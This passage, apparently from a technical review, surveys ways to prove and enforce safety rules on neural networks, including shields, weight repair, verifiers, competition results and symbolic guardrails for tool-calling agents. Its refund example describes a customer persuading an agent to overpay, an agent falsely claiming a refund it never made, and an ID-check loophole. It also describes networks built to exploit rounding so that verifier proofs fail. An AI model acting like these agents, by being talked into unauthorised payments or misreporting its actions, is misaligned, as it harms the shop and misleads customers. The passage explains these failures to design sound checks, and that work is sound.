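A badly tuned shield can be worse than none. With random thresholds, 11.7 per cent of runs broke a limit, compared with 7.9 per cent for the network alone. A shield that was merely too lenient would not have raised the rate, so some interventions probably caused violations. An intervention can take the system into states that the network would not otherwise have reached and may handle badly.

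Aegis also assumes that the motion is close to linear and that the safe states form a convex set, so it can't handle a choice between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

### Switching the shield on only where the proof fails

Testing every output takes time, and a substitute output can be safe but bad for the task. Verification-guided shielding reduces both problems. Before deployment, a verifier looks for parts of the input space where the network always obeys the rule. At run time, the shield tests outputs only for inputs outside those parts.

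The driving network computes y = ReLU(0.1d + 0.1v), with d up to 10 and v up to 30. Its output never exceeds 2 when v ≤ 10, so a verifier can prove a third of the protected region safe with one box. Adding a second box, with d ≤ 5 and v between 10 and 15, brings the proven share to 42 per cent. No collection of boxes can cover more than half, because the network breaks the rule whenever d + v is greater than 20. The owner can use the proven share to judge in advance how much the network may depend on its shield.

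Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, apply the method to robots that use foundation models, which are very large networks trained on broad collections of data. Existing verifiers cannot handle networks of this size, so Corsi and colleagues split the controller in two. The large network reads the camera image and the instruction and produces a list of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons uses this list and readings from safety sensors, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle in 11 directions, to choose the action.

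The verifier analyses only the small network and requires the rule to hold for every possible list. If the large network mistakes a wall for a doorway, the rule still forbids the small network from driving into it. But this arrangement doesn't suit a network that its owner can't modify at all, because someone has to train the small network and connect it to the large one. In the experiments, the large networks also received some training.

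The table shows the simulation results, all as percentages. "Cleared" is the share of the small network's input space that the verifier certified as safe. SmolVLA is a ready-made model that turns images and instructions into robot actions.

| Task | Cleared | Success without shield | Violations without shield | Success with shield | Steps replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving in a flat arena | 99.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.09 |
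| Indoor navigation, custom model | 78.9 | 73.1 | 1.3 | 71.3 | 0.12 |
| Indoor navigation, SmolVLA | 91.2 | 80.1 | 2.7 | 68.2 | 1.13 |
| Outdoor navigation | 82.7 | 89.6 | 1.6 | 87.2 | 0.74 |

There were no violations with the shield. Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small, but success with SmolVLA fell by 12 percentage points. The verifier had cleared more of SmolVLA's input space than it had for the other two navigation controllers, but clearing a large share does not help much if the robot spends its time in the uncleared part.

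The word "certified" also needs care here, because the verifier relies partly on sampling. With 99.99 per cent confidence, at most 0.5 per cent of the cleared volume is unsafe. The robot doesn't visit all inputs equally often, so the bound on the violation rate is

0.005 × (share cleared) × (highest density of visits),

where a density of 1 means that visits are spread evenly. For the custom indoor model and a highest density of 10, this gives 0.005 × 0.789 × 10, so up to 3.9 per cent of steps could break the rule. A robot that follows a few narrow routes may have a much higher density, which makes the bound weaker still.

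Corsi and colleagues also tested a version of the indoor controller on a physical wheeled robot. In 18 runs, the robot reached the goal 61.1 per cent of the time, with or without the shield. It collided in 27.8 per cent of runs without the shield and in none with it. Eighteen runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15 per cent. The robot has an easy fallback, since it can turn on the spot. The rules can refer only to what the safety sensors measure, so they cannot require the robot to keep a glass away from the edge of a table.

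### Repairing a network at its corner points

A shield leaves the fault in the network, but an owner who has the weights may be able to remove it. Sotoudeh and Thakur's polytope repair changes the weights of one layer so that the network provably obeys a rule for every input in a polytope. A polytope contains infinitely many inputs, but the method only has to check the corners of the pieces on which a ReLU network is linear, because the output stays within linear limits across a whole piece if it does so at the corners.

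Their example has one input x. For x ≥ 0, the network computes

y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

The rule requires y to lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for all x from 0.5 to 1.5. The original output falls from −0.5 at x = 0.5 to −1 at x = 1 and stays at −1, so it breaks the rule for every x above 0.8. Within the protected region, the graph is two line segments that meet at x = 1, so the corner points are x = 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Suppose the repair changes the weight in the first ReLU from 1 to 1 + Δ.

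| x | Original output | Output after the change | With Δ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 − 0.5Δ | −0.4 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 − Δ | −0.8 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1 − 1.5Δ | −0.7 |

The upper limit at x = 0.5 requires Δ to be at least −0.2, and the lower limit at x = 1 requires it to be at most −0.2. A single weight change of −0.2 therefore repairs the network for all inputs between 0.5 and 1.5. In general, a linear program finds the smallest change to the chosen layer that repairs the network, or proves that none exists.

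Changing a weight can also move the point where a piece begins. If the second ReLU became ReLU(2x − 1), its line would start at x = 0.5 instead of 1, and the list of corner points would be wrong. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by keeping two copies of the weights, one to determine which neurons are on and the other to calculate the values. The repair changes only the second copy, so the pieces stay where they are, but the output can then jump. If the second copy computes 2x − 1 while the first still switches the neuron on at x = 1, the neuron's value jumps from 0 to 1 at that point.

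Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on a digit classifier with 88,010 parameters that often failed on foggy images. They drew 100 lines, each from a clear image to its foggy version, and required the right answer at every point along them. This gave 16,024 corner points, and repairing the last layer took 18 seconds. Accuracy on other foggy images rose from 19.5 to 65.5 per cent, while accuracy on clear images fell by 5.9 percentage points. Fine-tuning, which continues training on the faulty examples, did better on both foggy and clear images with its best settings. But it gave no guarantee for points between the examples, and with other settings it lowered accuracy on clear images by 31.4 percentage points.

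Sotoudeh and Thakur couldn't repair a five-input ACAS Xu network over the whole region of a safety rule, because their software can list the network's linear pieces only in one or two dimensions. They instead repaired it on ten flat slices through the region, which took 21 seconds. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other known counterexamples and introduced no errors on 5,466 inputs that the network had previously handled correctly. The proof for the slices is correct, but the repaired network still breaks the full rule on the remaining 290 counterexamples.

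The method can handle larger networks if the owner specifies individual inputs instead of regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, so that it classified all 752 difficult photographs correctly. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 points, compared with 13 to 15 points for fine-tuning.

### Patches that fade outside the faulty region

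In the one-input example, the repair also changes outputs the rule doesn't constrain. At x = 2, the output rises from −1 to −0.6. Fu and Li (2021) object in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* that changing even one weight can affect outputs far from the fault. Their method, REASSURE, keeps the original weights and adds the output of a small patch network to the original network's output.

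Their example has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output should lie between 0 and 2:

y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂).

The network breaks the rule only in the region where both ReLUs are on. In that region, y = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at (1, 1).

REASSURE first looks for a linear correction p that brings the whole piece within the limits while keeping the largest change to the output as small as possible. Fu and Li give p = −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. This lowers the output at (1, 1) to 2, but at another corner of the piece, (0.2, 0.4), it lowers the output from 0 to −0.3, which is outside the limits. The correction p = 0.5 − 0.5x₁ − x₂ works because it makes the output 2.5x₁ − 0.5, which ranges from 0 to 2 on the piece.

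REASSURE then builds a support function s from ReLUs. It equals 1 on the faulty piece and falls to 0 just outside, over a strip whose width depends on a parameter γ. The patch is

ReLU(p + K·s − K) − ReLU(−p + K·s − K),

where K is the largest size of p anywhere in the input space. On the piece, s = 1 and the patch equals p. Where s = 0, both terms are zero. With γ = 10 and x₂ = 1, the patch is −0.75 at the edge of the piece (x₁ = 0.5), −0.24 at x₁ = 0.475 and zero at x₁ = 0.45. The repaired output therefore has no jumps.

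Fu and Li's soundness theorem states that the repaired network obeys the rule wherever REASSURE has patched it. Their theorem on side effects states that if γ is large enough:

- outputs do not change at all on pieces that don't touch a patched one;
- neighbouring pieces that obeyed the rule before still obey it.

REASSURE and polytope repair each fixed all 87 faulty pieces of a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs. Accuracy fell from 97.9 to 97.8 per cent with REASSURE and to 85.6 per cent with polytope repair. When the two methods repaired only 10 to 50 of the faulty pieces, polytope repair broke 4 to 8 per cent of the correct pieces under a mirror-image rule, while REASSURE broke none. But each REASSURE patch adds about 66 parameters, so 87 patches have more parameters than the original network, which has about 3,000.

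The number of pieces limits both methods. Sotoudeh and Thakur expect a network with m neurons and n inputs to have on the order of mⁿ pieces. The collision-avoidance network, with 125 neurons and three inputs, would have about two million. With ten inputs it would have about 10²¹, so listing every faulty piece in a large region would be impossible.

The largest network in Fu and Li's experiments was an image classifier with about 60 million parameters. They corrected its output on up to 50 photographs, and accuracy fell from 83.1 to 81.3 per cent. To keep the calculation manageable, they attached the patch near the end of the network, where it acts on internal features instead of pixels, so the theorem limits side effects only among those features. Two images that look different can have similar features, so a patch for one can change the output for the other.

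PatchPro, the method in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), repairs a network without listing the pieces or corners. It draws a box around each image and trains a separate patch for each box. During training, a verifier calculates an upper bound on how badly any input in the box can break the rule, and the program adjusts the patch until this bound reaches zero. A separate test on the input, called the indicator, determines which patch to add, so the result is a wrapper in the same sense as the clamp.

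Chi and colleagues used PatchPro to make digit classifiers robust. In one test with 500 boxes, in which each pixel could change by up to 0.3, PatchPro took 256 seconds and REASSURE took 3,248, both without loss of accuracy. Polytope repair took 1,934 seconds and reduced accuracy by 57.1 percentage points. Across tests, its accuracy loss ranged from under 1 point to 77.

Outside the boxes, PatchPro adds the patches for the class the original network predicts. This is meant to make other images more robust too, but it changes outputs about which nothing has been proved. For very large networks, PatchPro also works on internal features. It estimates their ranges from samples, and Chi and colleagues state that these repairs have no guarantee.

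### Access, side effects and trust

All three repair methods need the network's weights, whereas a shield needs only the network's inputs and outputs and a model of the surroundings. PatchPro leaves the original network unchanged, but its verifier still needs the weights.

Changing the driving network's weights has side effects that a clamp or a local patch avoids. At d = 10 and v = 30, the network's target speed is 2 metres per second too high. The smallest weight change that corrects this reduces the weight on v from 0.1 to about 0.033, but it also lowers the target speed on an open road, for example from 13 to 11 metres per second at d = 100 and v = 30. A clamp or patch that acts only when d ≤ 10 leaves that speed at 13. A shield that enforces rules about the future also changes later behaviour, because each intervention leads to different states.

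Using a shield means trusting the sensors, the predictions and the fallback every time it acts. A repair doesn't need predictions or a fallback, but it covers only the regions someone has specified, whereas a shield can also catch unknown faults. The smallest repair tends to put outputs exactly on a limit, as it did at −0.4 and −0.8 in the one-input example. A rounding error in the deployed program could then break the rule, so the limits used for the repair should be slightly stricter than the real ones.

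If the supplier delivers a new version of the network, the owner has to repeat the repair. A shield that predicts the next state and tests the fallback can stay as it is. An Aegis shield can keep its fallback, but the owner has to tune its threshold again, because Aegis set it by running the old network.

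## Proving that the rule holds, and what the proof costs

After retraining or repairing a network, its owner still has to find out whether it obeys the rule. For a protected region A and an allowed output set B, a verifier has to settle one question:

is there an x in A for which F(x) is not in B?

Most of the work goes into proving that no counterexample exists, because the proof has to cover infinitely many inputs, whereas anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once.

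### Why no fast general method is known

For ReLU networks and rules made of linear inequalities, the question of whether the rule holds is NP-complete. *SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) credits this result to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues. A problem is NP-complete if its solutions are easy to check, but finding them is as hard as solving a large family of logic puzzles. No known method solves these puzzles in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the puzzle's size.

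A benchmark called SAT ReLU, described by Ladner and colleagues, turns such puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions like "p or not q or r", and the task is to choose true or false for every letter so that all the conditions hold. Here is one way to build the network. Each letter becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the condition "p or not q or r" becomes the neuron

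ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r).

This neuron outputs 1 if all three parts are false and 0 otherwise. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every condition holds. But the inputs can take values between 0 and 1, and setting them all to 0.5 would satisfy every condition, because three halves add up to 1.5. To rule this out, the second output, y₂, adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x. Each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input to the network gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, so a verifier that was fast for all networks could also solve all these puzzles quickly.

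NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many individual cases are easier. Four verifiers settled all 100 puzzles in the benchmark, 50 with a solution and 50 without. The largest puzzles have 100 letters and therefore 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

### Intervals and splitting

The simplest kind of proof follows ranges through the network. Take the network

y = 2·ReLU(d/10) − ReLU(d/5),

with d from 0 to 10 and the rule y ≤ 1. The two terms always cancel, so the true output is 0 everywhere. A verifier that uses intervals calculates the range of each term separately and then combines the extremes.

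| Range of d | 2·ReLU(d/10) | ReLU(d/5) | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| 0 to 5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 5 to 10 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | −1 to 1 |

The bounds for the whole range are too loose to prove the rule. The upper bound of 2 combines the first term at d = 10 with the second at d = 0, but d cannot have both values at once. Splitting the range at d = 5 lowers the upper bound to 1 on each half, which proves the rule.

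In this example, a piece of width w gives bounds of −w/5 and w/5, so proving y ≤ 0.1 takes 20 pieces. It is also true that y ≤ 0, but no finite number of pieces can prove it. With five inputs, dividing each range into 20 would give 3.2 million boxes.

Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on the input. Both neurons above are on throughout the range, so the verifier can replace them with d/10 and d/5 and show without splitting that y = 2d/10 − d/5 = 0.

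If a neuron can be either on or off, the verifier bounds its output between straight lines. Suppose y = ReLU(z) − z/2, with z from −5 to 5. The lowest true value of y is 0. To find a lower bound, the verifier can replace ReLU(z) with the line αz, which never lies above ReLU(z) when α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound on y is −2.5. With α = 0.5, the two terms cancel and the bound is 0, which is exact. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, searches for good slopes using a method similar to the way networks are trained.

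When no slope is good enough, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron "on" and one with it "off", and drops each case as soon as the bounds prove the rule there. Thirty such neurons could produce about a billion cases, so the verifier's speed depends on dropping most of them early.

A clamped output needs none of this, because its proof doesn't depend on what is inside the network. The proof is equally short for a network of any size.

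### What current verifiers can settle

Ladner and colleagues ran 13 verifiers on 3,373 tasks in the main part of the 2026 competition. Each task consisted of a network, a rule and a time limit. α,β-CROWN settled 94 per cent of them. Vibecheck came second with 92 per cent and no wrong answers. Its developers spent two months directing an AI programming tool, Claude Code, which did most of the work. PyRAT came third with 79 per cent. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on selected benchmarks.

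| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
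| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

ACAS Xu shows how much verifiers have improved. Checking some of its rules originally took days or never finished, but three verifiers have now settled all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard its rules are to prove. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its rules let only a few pixels change. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The percentages also depend on which tasks were included, because the organisers of several benchmarks removed tasks that a simple method could already prove.

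No verifier proved any of the rules for the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are restricted to 1 and −1. Most of the rules were false.

Open cases can also make networks hard to compare. Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, tested two image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, giving the verifier α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds per image. The standard network classified 83.5 per cent of the images correctly, and the verifier proved it robust and correct on 66.0 per cent. A wider version classified 85.4 per cent correctly, but the verifier proved it robust and correct on only 60.3 per cent. The verifier ran out of time on 6.6 per cent of the images for the standard network and 14.3 per cent for the wider one. If all of those cases were in fact robust, the wider network would be ahead, by 74.6 to 72.6 per cent.

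Verifiers have bugs of their own. NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers and α,β-CROWN gave one, although these counts include missing or invalid counterexamples. Some false proofs may also have gone unnoticed. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, but the organisers of that benchmark had removed nearly all tasks with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every verifier to output proofs that a separate program can check.

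### SMLE: a network designed for cheap proofs

Francobaldi and Lombardi make verification require less computation by clipping one layer earlier. Most networks consist of a large part that computes a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a final layer that combines these numbers linearly. Their method, SMLE (Safe Machine Learning via Embedded Overapproximation), clips each number in the embedding between a lower and an upper limit before the final layer. Two small models, trained together with the rest of the network, calculate these limits from the input.

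The program checks a rule without analyzing the large part of the network. It searches for an input in the protected region and an embedding within the limits for which the final layer gives a forbidden output. If no such pair exists, the rule holds. The search takes polynomial time, however large the network is, if the limits are constant or linear in the input and the protected region and allowed output set are polytopes.

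Suppose the embedding is a single number z with limits of 0 and 1 + 0.1d, and the final layer computes y = 1.25z. The rule is 0 ≤ y ≤ 2 for d ≤ 10.

1. At d = 10, z can be as high as 2, which gives y = 2.5. The check returns this as a counterexample.
2. The program makes the smallest change to the final layer that corrects the output, measured by the sum of squares. The layer becomes y = 1.05z − 0.1, which gives exactly 2 at z = 2.
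3. Now z = 0 gives y = −0.1, a second counterexample.
4. The smallest change to the original layer that corrects both is y = z. The output then stays between 0 and 2 throughout the protected region, and the rule is proved.

The check is conservative. If the large part never produced a z above 1.5 near obstacles, the original layer already obeyed the rule, and the repair lowered the target speed unnecessarily. The limits also apply outside the protected region. At d = 100, z can't exceed 11, so the car can't go faster than 11 metres per second. With constant limits of 0 and 2, it could never go faster than 2 metres per second.

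During training, the program makes one such repair after each ordinary update of the weights. After training, it repeats the repair until the check finds no counterexample or it reaches a set number of attempts. To speed this up, it looks for the counterexample that would need the largest correction. This search is harder than the basic check, and the polynomial time limit does not apply to it. Francobaldi and Lombardi have not proved that the repairs always succeed, but the repairs succeeded for every network in their experiments.

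The experiments compared SMLE with two alternatives. One corrects the training labels to obey the rule and then trains an ordinary network on them. The other trains an ordinary network and corrects each output at run time by finding the most likely allowed answer. The tests covered artificial functions with random linear rules, 25 time series with limits on the jump between successive predictions, and five data sets in which certain labels must not occur together.

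Networks trained on corrected labels still broke the hardest rules in more than half of the test cases on the artificial functions. Correction at run time always worked, but for the label rules it could be up to about 8,000 times slower than an ordinary network. SMLE never broke a rule and took about twice as long as an ordinary network.

SMLE's accuracy was usually close to that of the alternatives, often slightly lower and sometimes higher. Part of any loss comes from the rule itself, since a random rule can forbid the correct answer. On the artificial functions, the networks trained on corrected labels scored higher than any rule-abiding predictor could, which was possible only because they broke the rules. Linear limits gave hardly any advantage over constant ones. With linear limits, SMLE explained 0.819 of the variation on the artificial functions and 0.953 on the time series, compared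 with 0.814 and 0.958 with constant limits.

### Training in a loop with a verifier

Developers can also keep an ordinary network and use a verifier's counterexamples as new training data. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (2024), repeat the following steps:

1. They train a network on the data.
2. A solver looks for inputs that break the rule and returns up to 50. If there are none, the network is certified and the loop ends.
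3. For each counterexample, a program finds the allowed output closest to the network's wrong one.
4. The program samples up to 20 similar examples around each corrected one, keeps those that obey the rule, and adds them to the data. Training then starts again with new random weights.

The paper's small example is the network y = −ReLU(2x + 8) + 5·ReLU(−3x − 7) + 2, with the rule that y ≤ 0 whenever x ≤ 0. The solver finds that x = −3 gives y = 10, and the program adds the example x = −3, y = 0. But the network breaks the rule for every x below about −2.4, and correcting one point doesn't determine the network's output at x = −10. The next network may fail somewhere else, so the loop isn't guaranteed to end.

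Zavatteri and colleagues tested the method on a data set about a household robot. The networks had 54 to 100 hidden neurons, took 28 facts about a room as input, and rated how appropriate each of eight actions would be. One rule required that mopping the floor get the lowest rating, or tie for it, whenever a child was within 0.6 metres. Another required that mopping near a person never get a higher rating than mopping near an animal.

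| | Child rule | Person and animal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed | 16–65 | 2–136 |
| Total time | 14 minutes to 2.5 hours | 43 seconds to 14 hours |
| Error of the first network | 0.059–0.066 | 0.059–0.063 |
| Error of the certified network | 0.061–0.067 | 0.066–0.161 |

For each rule, all 15 combinations of network shape and training speed produced a certified network. The child rule reduced accuracy only slightly. The comparison rule usually did too, but in the worst case it more than doubled the error. Training took far longer than verification, except for one network with 100 neurons, where verification took about two-thirds of the total time.

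Chung and Kousik (2025) object in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* that correcting individual points can turn into "whack-a-mole", because each correction may cause a violation elsewhere. Their method, which predates their ShardNet layer, trains on the whole set of outputs the network can produce from the protected region.

A hybrid zonotope describes a set by combining numbers that vary continuously from −1 to 1 with switches that are either −1 or 1. For example, if b is a switch and c varies continuously, b + 0.5c describes the positions from −1.5 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1.5, which could be the free space on either side of an obstacle. The output set of a ReLU network is also a hybrid zonotope, so the method can calculate it exactly. Each neuron adds four continuous numbers, one switch and three equations to the description.

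Chung and Kousik get a training signal by scaling the input set by a factor r and finding the smallest r at which the outputs touch the forbidden set. Suppose inputs run from −1 to 1, the network computes y = 2x, and outputs of 1 or more are forbidden. The outputs reach 1 at x = 0.5, so r = 0.5. Training minimises 1 − r, which is 0.5 here. If training reduces the weight from 2 to 0.8, r rises to 1.25. The input set would then have to grow by a quarter before any output became forbidden, so the rule holds.

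The exact calculation limits the network's size. Chung and Kousik report that the method is fast for up to 240 neurons. A network of that size needs 240 switches, 960 continuous numbers and 720 equations, not counting those for the input set. Finding r exactly is an NP-complete type of problem, so the training steps use a simpler linear program, and a full search confirms the rule at the end. Chung and Kousik used the method to train a controller that keeps a simple system within a safe set made up of several pieces, and to plan a parking manoeuvre for a drifting car.

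### How the kind of rule changes the proof

The examples so far mostly concern ranges and linear limits. The table shows what a verifier has to do for more expressive rules. All the competition results come from Ladner and colleagues and are for the best verifier.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the proof involves | Recent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | If d ≤ 10, then y ≤ 2 | Bounds on y, with splitting | All 186 ACAS Xu tasks settled |
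| Polytope | If d ≤ 0.5v, then y ≤ 2 | Extra inequalities or linear programs | Slower than boxes, and some verifiers can't read such rules |
| Union | If d ≤ 10, or d ≤ 20 and v ≥ 15, then y ≤ 2 | One proof for each piece | Time grows with the number of pieces |
| Nonlinear rule | If d ≤ v²/16, then y ≤ 2 | Bounds on squares and products | All 50 cruise-control tasks settled |
| Two runs or two networks | More distance never lowers y | Two networks at once, with twice the inputs | 46 proofs and 4 counterexamples for pairs of ACAS Xu networks |
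| A network in the rule | If the detector reports a stop sign, then brake | Both networks on the same input | Proofs for tiny image networks |
| Rule over time | The car never hits the wall | A model of the motion as well as the network | 6 proofs and 6 counterexamples for small controllers |

When a rule is a box, a polytope or a short list of either, only linear inequalities remain once the verifier has fixed which neurons are on. A square or a product of variables makes the rule nonlinear, so the verifier needs either further approximations or a slower exact method. The second version of VNN-LIB made it possible to write such rules for the competition, and only five verifiers scored on the cruise-control tasks.

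A rule that compares two runs of a network is harder to check because the verifier has to consider every pair of inputs. The competition also had 50 tasks about whether ACAS Xu's outputs always rise or fall with certain inputs. Four verifiers refuted all 50, so the results show that verifiers can find counterexamples to such rules, but not whether they can prove one that holds.

For rules with a learned detector, how hard the proof is depends on the size of both networks. Rules over time can be harder to prove than any others in the table. For agents or programs that can run without limit, some questions are undecidable, meaning no program can answer them correctly in every case.

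### From the network to the machine

The proof applies to the sensor readings and the rule as written, so it doesn't correct a mistake in either. The robot experiment may contain such a mistake. Its networks take distances rescaled to between 0 and 1, and 0.6 metres appears as 0.1 in both rules. This is correct for the distance to a child, which has a listed maximum of 6 metres, but the listed maximum for the nearest person is 5 metres. If the program divides each distance by its maximum, 0.1 means 0.5 metres for the nearest person, and the certified rule doesn't cover a person 0.55 metres away.

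**Rounding.** Because deployed networks round after every operation, the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, because the computer rounds the first sum back to 100,000,000. If it subtracts first, the result is 1.

An attacker can exploit this by building a network that calculates the expression as s and adds 100·ReLU(1 − s) to its output. In exact arithmetic, s is 1 and the added term is zero, so a proof that the output stays below 2 can be correct. On a computer that adds first, s is 0 and the output rises by 100. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the operations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also argue that proofs about the deployed version are much harder to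 compute.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, so this matters most for networks from an untrusted supplier. For other networks, outputs very close to a limit are the more common problem. In the 2026 competition, a counterexample that broke the rule only within a tolerance of 0.0001 received full points but didn't count as evidence against another verifier's proof. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 cruise-control rules and Vibecheck refuted 17, so they must have disagreed on at least one. The tolerance probably explains why neither lost points. As with repairs, a slightly stricter limit reduces the problem of outputs close to the limit.

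A clamp at the end of the program is less sensitive to rounding, because comparing two numbers doesn't round them. The developer still has to decide what happens if the network returns an error value instead of a number.

In a closed loop, a controller's output changes its next input, so a proof about single outputs does not show that a car will never hit a wall. A verifier can follow the range of possible states step by step, but its overestimates compound. If each step makes the range 10 per cent too wide, the range is more than 100 times too wide after 50 steps.

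An alternative is to find a set of safe states in which every state leads to another state in the set. A system that starts in the set then stays safe for as long as it runs. In the competition's benchmark of small controllers, the organisers combined the controller, the equations of motion and a learned description of the safe set into a single network, so an ordinary verifier could check the whole loop. A benchmark for a simulated quadrotor does the same, but replaces the equations of motion with another small network. The proof therefore does not account for any difference between that network and the real quadrotor's motion.

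*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduces VerSAILLE, which combines two proofs. A person first proves, in a logic for systems that combine software and physical motion, that any controller is safe if its actions stay within certain limits. VerSAILLE then turns those limits into a rule for the network, and a verifier checks that the network follows it. Together, the proofs show that the network keeps the system safe however long it runs.

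The braking car from the earlier shield example can illustrate this. It needs v²/16 metres to stop, and the network chooses an acceleration a every half second. The safe set contains all states with d ≥ v²/16. In half a second, the car travels 0.5v + 0.125a metres and its speed becomes v + 0.5a, so the rule for the network is:

if d ≥ v²/16, then d − 0.5v − 0.125a ≥ (v + 0.5a)²/16.

The shield tests this condition at every step while the car is running, whereas the verifier proves in advance that the network meets it in every safe state. Full braking (a = −8) is allowed everywhere in the safe set, so the network always has at least one permitted action. A network that meets the condition never leaves the safe set and never hits the wall. The formula needs a separate case if the car would stop within the half second.

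This rule contains squares, which most verifiers can't handle. Mosaic, the second part of the method, divides the problem into pieces, replaces the squares with linear approximations and passes the pieces to an ordinary verifier. Between 16 and 20 metres per second, for example, v² lies between 36v − 324 and 36v − 320, so the error in the stopping distance is at most 0.25 metres. If the verifier finds a possible counterexample within that margin, Mosaic uses exact arithmetic to check whether it is real, so the method is complete as well as sound.

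Teuber and colleagues applied it to networks for vertical aircraft collision avoidance. They proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and mapped the regions where counterexamples occur in others. Someone still has to supply the equations of motion and the safe set, and the proof applies only where those equations hold, so a proof that assumes a dry road does not cover an icy one.

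## Rule layers around language models and agents

Verifiers prove rules about quantities such as distance, speed and acceleration, but a language model reads and writes text, which has no such quantities. "How do I blow up a balloon?" is harmless, but changing "balloon" to "bridge" makes it dangerous. Software can turn sentences into lists of numbers, as it did for the chatbot that had to recognise questions about whether it was human. But nobody knows how to draw a box around those numbers that contains every harmful request and no harmless one.

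Rules become practical again when a language model works as an agent that can call outside programs, known as tools, to look up a booking or send a payment. To call a tool, the model fills in named fields such as an order number and an amount, and a program can test these values before the tool runs. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, call such tests symbolic guardrails and contrast them with neural guardrails, in which another language model judges whether the agent's behaviour is acceptable.

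### A refund tool

Suppose a shop's agent can call the tool refund(order, amount). The shop's policy allows refunds of up to 50 dollars, and only after the customer has confirmed the refund. A program between the agent and the payment system enforces this rule:

if the agent calls refund(order, amount), then amount ≤ 50 and the customer has confirmed this order and this amount.

The program rejects any call that breaks the rule. It tests only the fields, not the conversation, so the guarantee holds whatever the customer writes and whichever language model the shop uses. A customer may persuade the agent that the shop owes him 500 dollars, but the program will still reject the call. Lowering the amount to 50, as the clamp did with the car's speed, would be a mistake because the shop would pay a sum the customer had not confirmed.

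| Customer confirms | Agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dollars | calls for 40 | paid |
| nothing | calls for 40 | rejected |
| 60 dollars | calls for 60 | rejected |
| 20 dollars | calls for 40 | rejected |
| 40 dollars, twice | calls for 40, twice | 80 dollars paid |
| nothing | writes "I have refunded you 200 dollars" | message sent |

The customer who confirms twice gets 80 dollars because the rule checks each call separately. To prevent this, the program has to keep a running total for each order. The false message gets through because the agent never calls the tool. Such messages can be expensive. Hong and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to pay a customer its chatbot had misled.

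The program also has to get its facts from a source that the agent can't influence. If the agent filled in the "confirmed" field, it could enter "yes" without asking anyone. Having the program itself display the order and the amount and wait for the customer to press a button is safer. One guardrail that Hong and colleagues describe is weaker because the agent supplies the user's ID. The guardrail allows the agent to cancel a ticket only if that ID matches the ticket's owner. If a customer pretends to be the owner and the agent passes on the owner's ID, the check succeeds unless another program compares the ID with the customer's login.

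The rule offers no protection if the agent can reach the payment system another way, such as through a general tool that can send any web request. This is one reason rules suit agents with a narrow job and a short list of tools.

### How much of a policy can become rules

A company's real policy has many more requirements than the refund example, and some are vague. Hong and colleagues first reviewed 80 benchmarks, published up to March 2026, that test the security or safety of agents with tools. In 49, the agent receives no safety requirements, and in another 19 it receives only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only seven state requirements precise enough to check against a record of what the agent did.

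Unstated requirements can also be inconsistent. In a benchmark for sales software, one task requires the agent to refuse on privacy grounds to say whether a potential customer is "qualified". Another requires it to answer almost the same question, so no rule can satisfy both.

Hong and colleagues then examined three policies sentence by sentence. They excluded 100 of the 226 statements, some because they only gave information, and judged whether a program could enforce each of the remaining 126.

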